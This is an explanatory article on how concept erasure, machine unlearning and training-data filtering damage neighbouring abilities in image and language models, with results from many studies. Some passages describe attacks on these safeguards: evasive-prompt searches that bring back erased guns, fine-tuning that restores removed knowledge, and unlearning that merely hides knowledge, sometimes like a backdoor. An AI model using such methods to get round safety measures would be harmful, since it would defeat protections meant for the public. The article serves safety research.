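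Concept erasure usually acts on these layers. Some methods retrain them so that the model treats "car" as if the user had typed nothing, or as some other word. Others calculate the new weights with a formula, which is much quicker. A more recent group leaves the weights unchanged and edits the values while the model generates an image.

### Red cars, red buses and wooden birds

A developer who erases "car" from a model would want it to stop drawing red cars but still draw buses. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) found in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that, with one leading method, erasing "car" left the model able to draw a red car, and erasing "red car" spoiled its pictures of a red bus.

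They tested this systematically with 79 everyday objects. For each object they wrote 64 prompts, by adding or leaving out a size, a colour and a material, as in "small red wooden car". That made 5,056 prompts. They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, generated four pictures per prompt, and had four image-recognition models judge what was in them. One of the four, CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, gave these results for version 1.4:

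| Erasure method | Erased concept still appears | Other concepts drawn correctly | Attribute appears on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 92% | 35% |
| UCE | 30% | 67% | 52% |
| RECE | 23% | 58% | 57% |
| MACE | 29% | 55% | 59% |
| SPM | 34% | 53% | 61% |
| ESD | 33% | 54% | 61% |
| AdvUnlearn | 25% | 55% | 60% |

UCE did the least damage, but the model still lost about a quarter of its ability to draw other things. Concepts close to the target suffered most. After any of the methods erased "blue couch", for example, the model could not draw a blue chair. The table also shows some trade-off between forgetting and keeping, since RECE erased more than UCE and did more damage. But SPM erased the least and did the most damage, so thorough erasure doesn't explain the damage it caused.

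The last column comes from prompts that name two objects and give an attribute to the one that the developer has erased. For example, when the prompt asked for a wooden bench and a bird, the model left out the bench and drew a wooden bird. The original model made mistakes of this kind too, but erasure raised their frequency by 17 to 26 percentage points. Erasing the bench didn't remove the effect of the word "wooden", which maps of the cross-attention layers showed shifting from the bench's part of the picture to the bird's.

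Models could usually still generate the members of a category after it was erased. After the erasure of "vehicle", 92% to 95% of prompts for particular vehicles still produced one, compared with 96% before. Kitchen objects were among the easiest to erase, but the figure for them was still 59% to 66%. Saha and colleagues got better results by erasing every variant of an object, such as "red couch" and "large couch", one after another. Erasing the same variants all at once worked less well.

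Couches and buses are stand-ins for the content that worries developers, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to real misuse by erasing "gun". Co-Erasing, an earlier method, learns from reference pictures as well as words, and it appears to have learned the general look of a gun held in the hand. The share of correct pictures fell from 93% to 40% for cameras and from 98% to 53% for phones. UCE, which uses only words, kept cameras at 87%, but an automated search for evasive prompts still brought back guns in 36% of attempts, compared with 10% for Co-Erasing.

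Their own method, TICoE, seems to avoid much of this trade-off. It blends many phrasings of the target, so that rewording a request is less likely to get around the removal, and uses reference pictures at several levels of detail to separate the gun from things that resemble it. Cameras stayed at 92% and phones at 96%, while the same automated attack succeeded in 2% of attempts. These are the inventors' results on a few chosen neighbours, but they show that removing guns didn't require the losses seen under Co-Erasing.

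### Erasing one face and keeping the others

Real people are a harder case, because all faces have a great deal in common. The values that Stable Diffusion uses to draw Bruce Lee also carry information about faces in general. AdaVD, a method from 2025, records the value $t$ for the target and subtracts from every similar value $v$ the part that points the same way:

$$v' = v - \delta\,\frac{\langle t, v\rangle}{\langle t, t\rangle}\, t$$

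The factor $\delta$ stays close to zero unless $v$ resembles the target. When another person's face raises $\delta$, the subtraction removes some of what that face shares with the target's.

CARE, which Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) introduced in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, subtracts along a different direction. The developer records values for a small bank of concepts to keep, normally six, and collects them as the rows of a table $B$. The new direction is

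$$d = \left(\tfrac{1}{M}B^{\top}B + \gamma I\right)^{-1} t$$

where $M$ is the number of kept concepts and $I$ is the identity matrix. The formula shrinks any part of $t$ that the kept concepts use heavily, and the setting $\gamma$ controls how strongly it does so.

In a simplified example, each value has two numbers, the first for general face structure and the second for what is peculiar to Bruce Lee. Lee's value is (1, 1), and another actor's is (2, 0). With the gate fully open, AdaVD turns Lee's value into (0, 0) but also turns the other actor's into (1, −1), which removes half of that actor's face structure. With one kept concept at (2, 0) and $\gamma$ set to 0.5, the new direction is about (0.22, 2), which points almost entirely at what is peculiar to Lee. Subtracting along it turns Lee's value into about (0.88, −0.10) and the other actor's into about (1.98, −0.22), so Lee's identity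 is nearly gone and both actors' face structure is largely intact.

The measured gains were real but uneven. Upman and colleagues used a score called FID for how far a set of pictures differs from those of the unedited model, with lower scores meaning less disturbance. After the erasure of Bruce Lee, the scores for four other people were:

| Person to keep | MACE | SPM | AdaVD | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
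| Tom Cruise | 71.20 | 28.54 | 13.11 | 5.89 |
| Marilyn Monroe | 74.80 | 26.89 | 6.68 | 3.29 |
| Anne Hathaway | 75.05 | 9.46 | 6.39 | 5.07 |
| Melania Trump | 68.83 | 7.83 | 5.08 | 4.37 |

CARE also erased Lee more thoroughly than AdaVD. But AdaVD had already achieved most of the improvement over the older methods, and CARE's further gain is large for Tom Cruise and modest for Melania Trump. Both CARE and AdaVD are quick. CARE takes 1.2 seconds to prepare and adds 0.7% to the time needed to generate each picture, whereas erasing ten concepts with SPM takes about 20 hours of training.

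CARE is fast because it leaves the model's weights alone, but this also means that anyone with their own copy of Stable Diffusion can run it without CARE. Upman and colleagues tested CARE only on version 1.4, with a few characters, artists and celebrities, and they didn't try the variations in wording that defeated other methods in the tests with cars and couches.

The results were also sensitive to the choice of $\gamma$. In a smaller trial with Bruce Lee, settings of 0.05 and 0.10 protected the other faces so well that the model went on drawing Lee almost as before, while at 0.20 the erasure worked. A bank of kept concepts too similar to the target also weakened erasure, because it protected part of what the developer wanted to remove. When Snoopy and Mickey Mouse were erased together, CARE preserved the other characters better than AdaVD but left more of Mickey. After erasing Melania Trump,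 CARE produced slightly worse pictures of Anne Hathaway than AdaVD did (6.85 against 6.52, where lower is better). Upman and colleagues attribute this to entanglement between Trump's identity and the faces they wanted to keep.

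## Why does removing one ability damage others?

Erasing one face from an image generator can damage how it draws another because it uses some of the same internal structure for both. Harmful and harmless abilities can also depend on the same facts, and a model can sometimes assemble a harmful answer from harmless parts. Better unlearning methods can prevent much of the damage from shared structure, but they can't do much about the other two problems.

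### What harmful and harmless abilities share

A doctor needs to know a drug's lethal dose to avoid a fatal overdose, and a poisoner needs the same number to cause one. When two uses depend on the same fact, even a perfectly precise deletion takes it from both. Li and colleagues warned when they introduced the WMDP test that unlearning cybersecurity knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers. They suggested managing this through access, by giving everyday users the unlearned model and keeping the original for approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, which doesn't make the deletion itself more precise. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) adds that the harm depends on the user too, since someone needs knowledge of their own to turn a model's instructions into a dangerous substance.

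Removing one ability can damage another that uses different facts if the network handles both in similar ways. For example, a person could know how to weaken a virus for a vaccine without knowing how to make it spread more easily. But both tasks involve genes, mutation and infection, so a network may produce similar patterns of activation, called representations, for both. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), hazardous and benign tasks share vocabulary, sentence structure and lines of reasoning, so training that impairs one changes weights that the other needs. This damage isn't inevitable, because a network could in principle represent the two separately.

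A model may also be able to build a harmful answer from pieces of knowledge that are each harmless. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that a model that has forgotten one way of making a chemical might work it out again from the ordinary chemistry it kept, or find a different route to something harmful. To prevent this through unlearning, a developer would have to remove the ordinary chemistry as well. Barez and colleagues consider privacy a better use of unlearning, because a request to delete personal data concerns specific, identifiable items. Deleting one person's home address, for example, should affect few other answers.

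### Concepts as directions

The geometry of shared representations makes some of the damage predictable. An activation with only two numbers could be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but they still have lengths and directions. According to the explainer *J-Space*, information about a concept often behaves approximately like a direction among these activations. Researchers can therefore often strengthen or weaken a concept by adding or subtracting an arrow in that concept's direction.

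The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap. It is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose $u$ is the direction of a harmful concept, scaled to length 1, and $b$ is the arrow for a benign one. Deleting the harmful direction from every activation turns $b$ into

$$b' = b - \langle b, u\rangle\, u$$

By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of what remains is

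$$\lVert b'\rVert^2 = \lVert b\rVert^2\,(1-\cos^2\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two. The benign concept therefore loses a share of its squared length equal to the squared cosine.

For example, let $u$ be (1, 0). A benign concept at (0.3, 0.954) has a cosine of 0.3 with $u$. Deleting the component along $u$ leaves (0, 0.954), so the concept loses 9% of its squared length. A second benign concept, at (0.7, 0.714), has a cosine of 0.7 and loses 49%. Its cosine is a little over twice as large as the first concept's, but its loss is more than five times as large.

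A developer could instead protect the benign concept by deleting only the part of $u$ at right angles to it, much as LOCUS does. This leaves the benign concept intact, but 9% of the harmful concept's squared length remains in the first example and 49% in the second.

A subject like virology presumably takes up many directions, and if they are at right angles to one another, the losses from removing them add up. Removing five such directions, each with a cosine of only 0.3 to the benign concept, would remove 45% of that concept's squared length. Unrelated concepts should lose much less. For two directions chosen at random in a space of 4,096 dimensions, removing one takes away an average of 1/4,096 of the other's squared length.

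Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, derive a similar rule for one kind of unlearning. They study linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, and apply gradient ascent to a single deleted example $x_f$. For any retained example $x_q$, they compare the squared error with that of a model retrained without $x_f$:

$$\text{extra error} \approx c\,\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2$$

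The factor $c$ is the same for every retained example. If all the examples have the same length, removal adds more than five times as much error to an example with a cosine of 0.7 to the deleted example as to one with a cosine of 0.3. Dolgova and Stich saw a similar pattern in a network that recognises handwritten digits. After the network unlearned the digit 9, it lost the most accuracy on the digits whose representations were most similar to those of 9.

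They also show why a retain set doesn't fully solve the problem. In a simple model of unlearning with random labels, further training on the whole retain set restored correct predictions for that set, but not for new examples close to the deleted ones. A developer who checks only the retained examples could miss this damage. They instead replace the random labels with the predictions of a small model trained only on retained examples near the deleted ones. On a collection of small photographs, this brought the unlearned model much closer to a retrained one.

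In language models, too, unlearning tends to affect retained facts more when they are similar to the forgotten ones. *GONE* (2026) compared retained facts by how closely their representations resembled those of forgotten facts. After unlearning, the probability of a correct answer differed by 10% between the most and least similar quarters. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) also found that answers changed more when they were closer to the forget set, and it proposes training on those nearby examples more often during unlearning.

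### Where the geometry fails

A 49% loss of squared length doesn't imply a 49% loss of ability, because later layers may still work well with what remains, or the network may hold the same information elsewhere. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024), researchers removed harmful knowledge from two models and asked them 100 harmless questions on closely related subjects. Llama 3.1 still gave detailed, useful answers to 97% of them, and a Mistral model to 99%. The test was small and the researchers left a systematic study for later, but it shows that removing harmful knowledge doesn't always seriously damage a model's answers on closely related subjects.

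A concept may also need more than one direction to represent it. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning* treats a model's abilities as points on a curved surface, with hazardous and benign ones close together on either side of a boundary. A direction that separates them in one place may not do so elsewhere. The method therefore runs harmless questions from the same field through the model and uses the main directions in their activations to estimate what to protect.

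Most unlearning also changes weights over many training steps rather than simply deleting an arrow. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) tested how well similarity predicts forgetting when a small model, OLMo-1B, learns new tasks. The measures included similarity of wording, similarity of representations and the dot product of gradients, which predicts the damage from one small training step. None had a correlation above 0.1 with what the model forgot.

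That is a serious problem for predicting forgetting in general. It weakens the evidence on unlearning less, because unlearning deliberately targets a chosen piece of knowledge, while learning a new task doesn't. But which facts are lost in unlearning also depends on the method. In the Harry Potter and senator tests by Shah and colleagues, well-connected facts were the most likely to survive one method and the most likely to be lost with another.

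### A controlled test on Wikipedia

Facts with similar representations also tend to have similar subjects and wording, so these correlations can't establish that entanglement causes the damage. A better test needs models that learned from the same data but differ in how much structure their subjects share. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models for this purpose.

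Each model had 254 million weights and learned from English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens. The forget set was every article on biology, about 3.7% of the total. Articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and the earth and environment formed an "adjacent" group. The retain set was everything else, including history, geography, culture and the sciences less related to biology.

Wybitul and colleagues separated biology from other subjects with selective gradient masking, a training method designed to confine a subject to a removable part of the network. In each of a model's 16 layers, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, which pass information between words. Training on biology articles changed only the weights in this reserved part. The researchers switched the part off for a random 10% of the other articles, so the model learned to do without it.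 They trained the whole network normally on the remaining articles.

Of the six models, one had only normal training, four switched to masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their training, and one used masking throughout. To check that masking had worked, Wybitul and colleagues compared the models' final-layer activations for articles from the different groups. On all three measures, biology became more separate from the other subjects as the share of masking increased, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%. Medicine and the other adjacent subjects separated from biology only about two-thirds as much as the unrelated subjects did, perhaps because their articles contain some biology.

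The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to every model, without giving the methods any information about the reserved part:

- Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the loss on biology, especially on words the model predicts confidently, and lowers it on the retain set.
- Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) trains on the retain set while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values.
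- RMU moves the activations for biology towards a random point.

Each method was tested at four to six settings, and every run was repeated five times. A run stopped early if the model became slightly worse at biology than a model trained without any biology, because further training would only have broken it.

The main comparison is between models that have forgotten the same amount, measured as a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology. After that rise, the probability a model assigns to the correct next word has typically fallen by about a third. The table compares the damage to the most separated models with that to the normally trained one.

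| Method | Damage to unrelated subjects | Damage to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| WDR | About 1.3 times lower, but error ranges overlap | Lower, but error ranges overlap |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear difference |

The evidence is clearest for WGA, where the three models with the most masking formed a distinct group with much less damage. The same was true for the adjacent subjects, which are the hardest to protect because they are closest to biology and none of the methods trained on them. A developer who removes biology from a normally trained model should therefore expect it to get worse at medicine, but separating the subjects beforehand could greatly reduce the damage.

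The evidence from the other methods is weaker. WDR's improvement is small enough that it might be chance. With RMU, the model with only 20% masking did about as well on unrelated subjects as models with far more masking, which doesn't fit the expected order. RMU also did about a hundred times less damage than WDR to start with, so reducing that damage fourfold has little practical value. Choosing RMU over WDR protected the unrelated subjects far more than separating them from biology did.

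Wybitul and colleagues call their result direct evidence that entanglement is one cause of collateral damage, but they acknowledge that the altered training may have changed other properties of the models too. One obvious candidate is the location of knowledge, because masking puts new knowledge of biology into less than 2% of each layer's neurons. Knowledge in one small place might be easier to remove even if its representations overlapped with others. The experiment rules out differences in data or unlearning method as the explanation, which earlier studies could not.

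The models were also tiny by current standards, and the masking targeted all of biology. A developer worried about weapons wants to remove only a small part of biology, which is probably much more entangled with the rest of biology than biology is with history. The masking took place during pretraining, so a developer can't apply this approach to an existing model without retraining it.

Tang and Khanna tried something similar on existing models in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026). They first trained a model only to separate its representations of the forget set from those of the retain set, and a standard unlearning method then worked better. Adding this stage reduced one measure of entanglement by as much as 88% without worsening performance on the retain set. This supports the same conclusion, although the first stage used the text that the model later had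 to forget and may have weakened that knowledge directly.

### Are single neurons less mixed than researchers thought?

Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, long had reason to expect even unrelated subjects to be entangled. Anthropic (2023) described individual neurons as poor units for understanding a network because many respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting their representations overlap. If most neurons responded to unrelated things, switching some off to remove one subject would damage others almost at random.

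In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped produce some of the original examples. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons had one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations researchers include.

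Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study to Cammarata's essay, tested how many neurons matter at any moment. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the studied neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A pseudonymous reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same 2.9% limit on added loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number, rising from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000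 in the largest. The reply did not test the claim that 90% of neurons have one main job.

This evidence makes clean removal somewhat more plausible when the subjects are unrelated. If few neurons respond to both cats and cars, removing one subject may not damage the other, and a developer can inspect a neuron's role before changing it. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes an unusually tidy case in which six neurons help a model choose the word "an". Removing them changed the model's predictions a lot, by 4.99 on a standard measure. Removing every other neuron in the same layers, except four that are "always on", changed the predictions by only 0.053. But knowledge of how to build a weapon is much broader than this grammatical habit.

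The evidence is much less encouraging for dual-use subjects, because a neuron can respond to a single concept and still serve many purposes. Cammarata found that image networks with less capacity used one neuron for many kinds of car, while those with more capacity had separate neurons for particular cars. The sharing that remains is therefore mostly between related things, and dangerous and harmless biology are closely related. For example, vaccine research and weapon making could both depend on a neuron that responded only to viral mutation.

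Even clean neurons, which have clear meanings, can influence one another in unwanted ways. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that a network's components pass information through a shared channel with limited room, so a component can have strong connections to others that it never normally works with. Changing one component could therefore have effects that aren't apparent from its role.

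Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong generally requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent concepts related to the fact. One neuron in a Llama 3.1 model adds the word "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. Although the neuron has a clear job and the two facts don't come up at the same time, switching it off to weaken the model's knowledge of password cracking would also weaken its knowledge of the Bible.

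In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models after unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. Some seemed to work like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Hiding the knowledge may partly explain why some methods damage other abilities so little, since a model that keeps the dangerous knowledge also keeps any harmless knowledge entangled with it.

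## Does filtering the training data avoid the damage?

Data filtering avoids the most direct kind of collateral damage. Unlearning changes weights that other abilities also use, but a model trained on filtered data never learned the dangerous material, so the developer has nothing to remove. However, filters make mistakes and discard harmless examples along with harmful ones. Even a perfect filter removes whatever else the model would have learned from the harmful examples, such as the ordinary biology in a paper on a dangerous virus.

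### Filters that removed women from the data

In 2022, OpenAI filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the hundreds of millions of captioned images it used to train DALL·E 2. It built its own classifiers, starting from a few hundred examples of each category, and set them to catch nearly everything harmful even if they also caught many harmless pictures. It reasoned that teaching a model more later is much easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed pictures didn't break OpenAI's content policy.

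OpenAI tested the filters by training two copies of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy generally drew less explicit content, but it also drew fewer women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy drew more men than women, and the filtered copy drew almost only men. This was probably because the filters had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the training captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filters' classifiers might also be biased.

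Its remedy was to make some of the remaining pictures count for more in training. OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and turned the guess into a weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

In OpenAI's example, a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Dogs then make up a third of what remains. Since they were half of the original, each dog gets a weight of 1/2 ÷ 1/3 = 1.5, while each cat gets 1/2 ÷ 2/3 = 0.75. A dog now counts twice as much as a cat, which restores the original balance. OpenAI kept the classifier weak so that it would learn broad categories of pictures rather than the filter's exact rule.

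After reweighting, "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original frequency. On the prompts where bias had appeared, the GLIDE copy that OpenAI retrained with these weights also behaved much more like the model trained on unfiltered data. The repair was easy for a developer who thought to look for the problem, and counting the words took only minutes. But reweighting cannot restore lost variety, because giving an image more weight doesn't add new images to the training data.

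Stability AI had similar trouble with Stable Diffusion 2 later that year. According to its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), an adult-content filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people" in the training data, and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. After complaints, the company released version 2.1 with a less aggressive filter that still removed adult content.

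The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that OpenAI also relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images in the next version of its model, and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This provided more training data and reduced the model's bias against drawing women. An early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce sexual pictures. OpenAI tackled this partly with checks on requests and finished images, evidently preferring not to remove every doubtful picture from the training data.

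Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, released in June 2024, is a more notorious case, but the evidence that filtering caused its problems is much weaker. The model handled written words in pictures well but often drew badly deformed people, even when a user asked only for someone napping in a living room. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* reported that some users blamed censorship by Stability AI. Given what happened with Stable Diffusion 2, it is plausible that filtering out nudity had left the model with too few bodies to learn from, but this is the users' conjecture. Stability AI later conceded that the release "didn't fully meet our standards" but gave no cause, as PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* reported. Version 3.5 could draw women lying on grass, a scene that had become a joke after the earlier release,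 but this doesn't show that filtering was the cause, since better training could have fixed the problem with or without a looser filter.

### A controlled test on image generators

Companies change many things between versions of a product, which makes the effect of a filter hard to isolate. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) isolated it by training the same image generator, with 1.2 billion weights, on collections that differed only in size and share of unsafe images. An automatic classifier, LlavaGuard, had marked 96,000 of the 7.94 million original images as unsafe, about 1.2%. The researchers removed these images from the training data for one version of the model and repeated them in the data for others to raise the unsafe share.

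Each model then generated 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content such as violence, nudity or self-harm. The table gives the results for the four large collections. FID here compares the pictures with real photographs, and lower is again better.

| Unsafe training images | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Unsafe outputs, harmless prompts | FID |
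|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 28.1 |
| 1.2% (original) | 20.6% | 0.9% | 27.9 |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.0 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 27.7 |

Filtering the original collection prevented about a fifth of the unsafe pictures. It made no difference for harmless requests, which hardly ever produced an unsafe picture with any version of the model. Sexual content and nudity depended most on the training data, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship with it. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model has to be trained on images of nudity to draw it, but can convey humiliation by combining ordinary things.

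A model trained on no pictures marked unsafe still produced unsafe pictures for 16.6% of prompts. Part of the explanation is its text encoder, which was trained on a separate, huge set of web data that the researchers didn't filter. When they replaced it with SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to unlearn unsafe associations, the rate fell to 9.6%. Replacing it with ordinary CLIP, which lacks that safety training, gave a rate of 14.7%, so most of the improvement seems to come from the safety training rather than the change of encoder.

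Friedrich and colleagues also conclude that the share of unsafe images matters and their absolute number doesn't. When they put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a collection of only a million, unsafe outputs rose to 26.2%. Every training run processed the same total number of images, so the model saw each unsafe image about eight times as often in the small collection. The test shows that the number of different unsafe images matters little, but it can't separate the effect of their share from the effect of how many times the model sees them.

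They found no consistent loss of quality as measured by FID, the match between picture and caption, or predicted human preference, and they call filtering "effectively free". These results are good evidence for this model and these measures, but there are several reasons not to extend them to every image generator.

The training pictures came from collections made with two other image generators, FLUX and Midjourney. Very few were unsafe, so the filter removed only 1.2% of the data, compared with about 5% for DALL·E 2. A filter applied to photographs from the web might remove many more ordinary pictures of people. The quality scores also measure either whole sets of pictures or each picture as a whole, so they could miss badly drawn limbs like those people mocked in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. None of the scores would show whether a filter had reduced the share of women. The result therefore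 doesn't contradict OpenAI's experience with DALL·E 2.

The safety gain was also fragile. Developers often finish an image generator by fine-tuning it on a small set of attractive pictures. When Friedrich and colleagues did this with about 3,100 images, none of them classed as unsafe, the share of unsafe outputs from the fully filtered model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. That model was still safer than the others after fine-tuning, but it was now about as unsafe as the model trained with 5% unsafe images had been before fine-tuning. Part of the rise may come from greater realism, which makes a disturbing picture more likely to count as unsafe.

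The exact percentages also depend on which classifier scores the images. Across four automatic classifiers, the filtered model's rate ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, though all four showed that more unsafe training images led to more unsafe outputs. Felix Friedrich, the lead author, works at Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX and provided computing power for the study. The company has an interest in how people judge the safeguards on image generators, but the study also reported the unflattering finding that newer models tend to be less safe than older ones. The researchers have released their models and pictures for others to check.

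### Keeping dangerous biology out of a text model

Filtering text for dangerous knowledge is harder, because harmless biology uses much of the same vocabulary. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Deep Ignorance*, training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats, and their filter flagged any training document containing two or more of the terms.

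The stronger version of the filter discarded every flagged document, removing 8.42% of the main training data. In a milder version, a classifier read the flagged documents in the final stage of training and cleared nearly half of them. This two-step filter took about a day and a half on 80 processors, less than 1% of the computing needed for training. However, applying it to an existing model still means repeating the pretraining.

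O'Brien and colleagues found no loss on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology. A loss would be most likely in harmless biology, because the filter removed so much of it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they expect better classifiers to remove less harmless text.

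Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the dangerous topics. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of the WMDP test, where random guessing would score 25%, so they set aside the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version that never shows the model the options side by side, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The longest-answer shortcut is also a reason for caution about unlearning results that rely on the original test.

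The knowledge was also hard to put back. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on dangerous subjects.

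The opposite happened with the image generator, where harmless fine-tuning brought unsafe pictures back. O'Brien and colleagues, writing about text models, suggest a possible reason, which is that filtering works well against precise knowledge found in only a few documents, and badly against general tendencies such as using toxic language. In earlier experiments by other researchers, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model has to recognise toxic language to avoid it. Drawing a bloody scene probably requires little rare knowledge, so it may be closer to a general tendency than to precise knowledge such as how to make a virus.

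Filtering doesn't help when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given each paper's summary. A chatbot that can search the web might find such a paper without the user's help, although the user could presumably find it too. Adding circuit breaking blocked the answers based on supplied summaries, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

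### Why filtering tokens costs less than filtering documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even when only one sentence is dangerous. Suppose a 1,000-token article about a disease contains 800 medical tokens, and a 1,000-token article about farming contains a 50-token passage on vaccines grown in sweet potatoes. A developer who wants to remove medical knowledge can discard the disease article, which removes 800 of the 850 medical tokens along with 200 harmless ones. To remove the other 50, the developer must also discard the farming article and lose another 950 harmless tokens. A perfect token filter would remove all 850 medical tokens and nothing else.

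The scattered passages matter because models can learn from them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up basic French from short phrases in English documents. They tested removing medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights while trying to preserve knowledge of biology. Medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge because models this small learn too little about weapons for a useful test.

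The researchers labelled individual tokens using a tool that splits a larger model's activations into recognisable features. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. The label could also spread to neighbouring tokens, so that all of "insert the catheter" counted and not just "catheter". The researchers then trained a small classifier on these labels. It uses the words on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or to computer security.

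Rathi and Radford then had two ways to filter out the medical tokens. Loss masking keeps a medical word in the input but doesn't train the model to predict it. Removal doesn't train the model to predict the word either, and also replaces it with a placeholder in the input. To compare loss masking with document filtering, they varied how strict each filter was, filtering out between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both methods reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, loss masking consistently did less damage to knowledge of biology.

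They express the effect on medicine as a compute slowdown. If a filtered model uses an amount of computing $C$ in training, they find the smaller amount $C'$ at which an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally well:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C'} \qquad \text{where} \qquad L_{\text{unfiltered}}(C') = L_{\text{filtered}}(C)$$

Here $L$ is the loss on medical text. For the largest model, token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

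Loss falls more and more slowly as computing increases, so a 7,000-fold difference in computing can correspond to a moderate difference in loss. The computing used for the models also varies by a factor of only about 100, so the 7,000 figure seems to rely on extending the trend below the smallest model. The exam results are easier to interpret. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to random guessing. Token filtering lowered scores slightly in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

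Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues saw the same trend in models with up to 5 billion weights (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026), and those models still performed close to normal on the subjects that were kept. The researchers suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can get from any text, while larger models learn more that is specific to each subject and so miss more when that subject is absent.

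A model trained on filtered data may confidently give wrong answers about the removed topics instead of stating that it lacks the information. One of Rathi and Radford's models, when asked common health questions, described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Developers may therefore still want to add refusal training.

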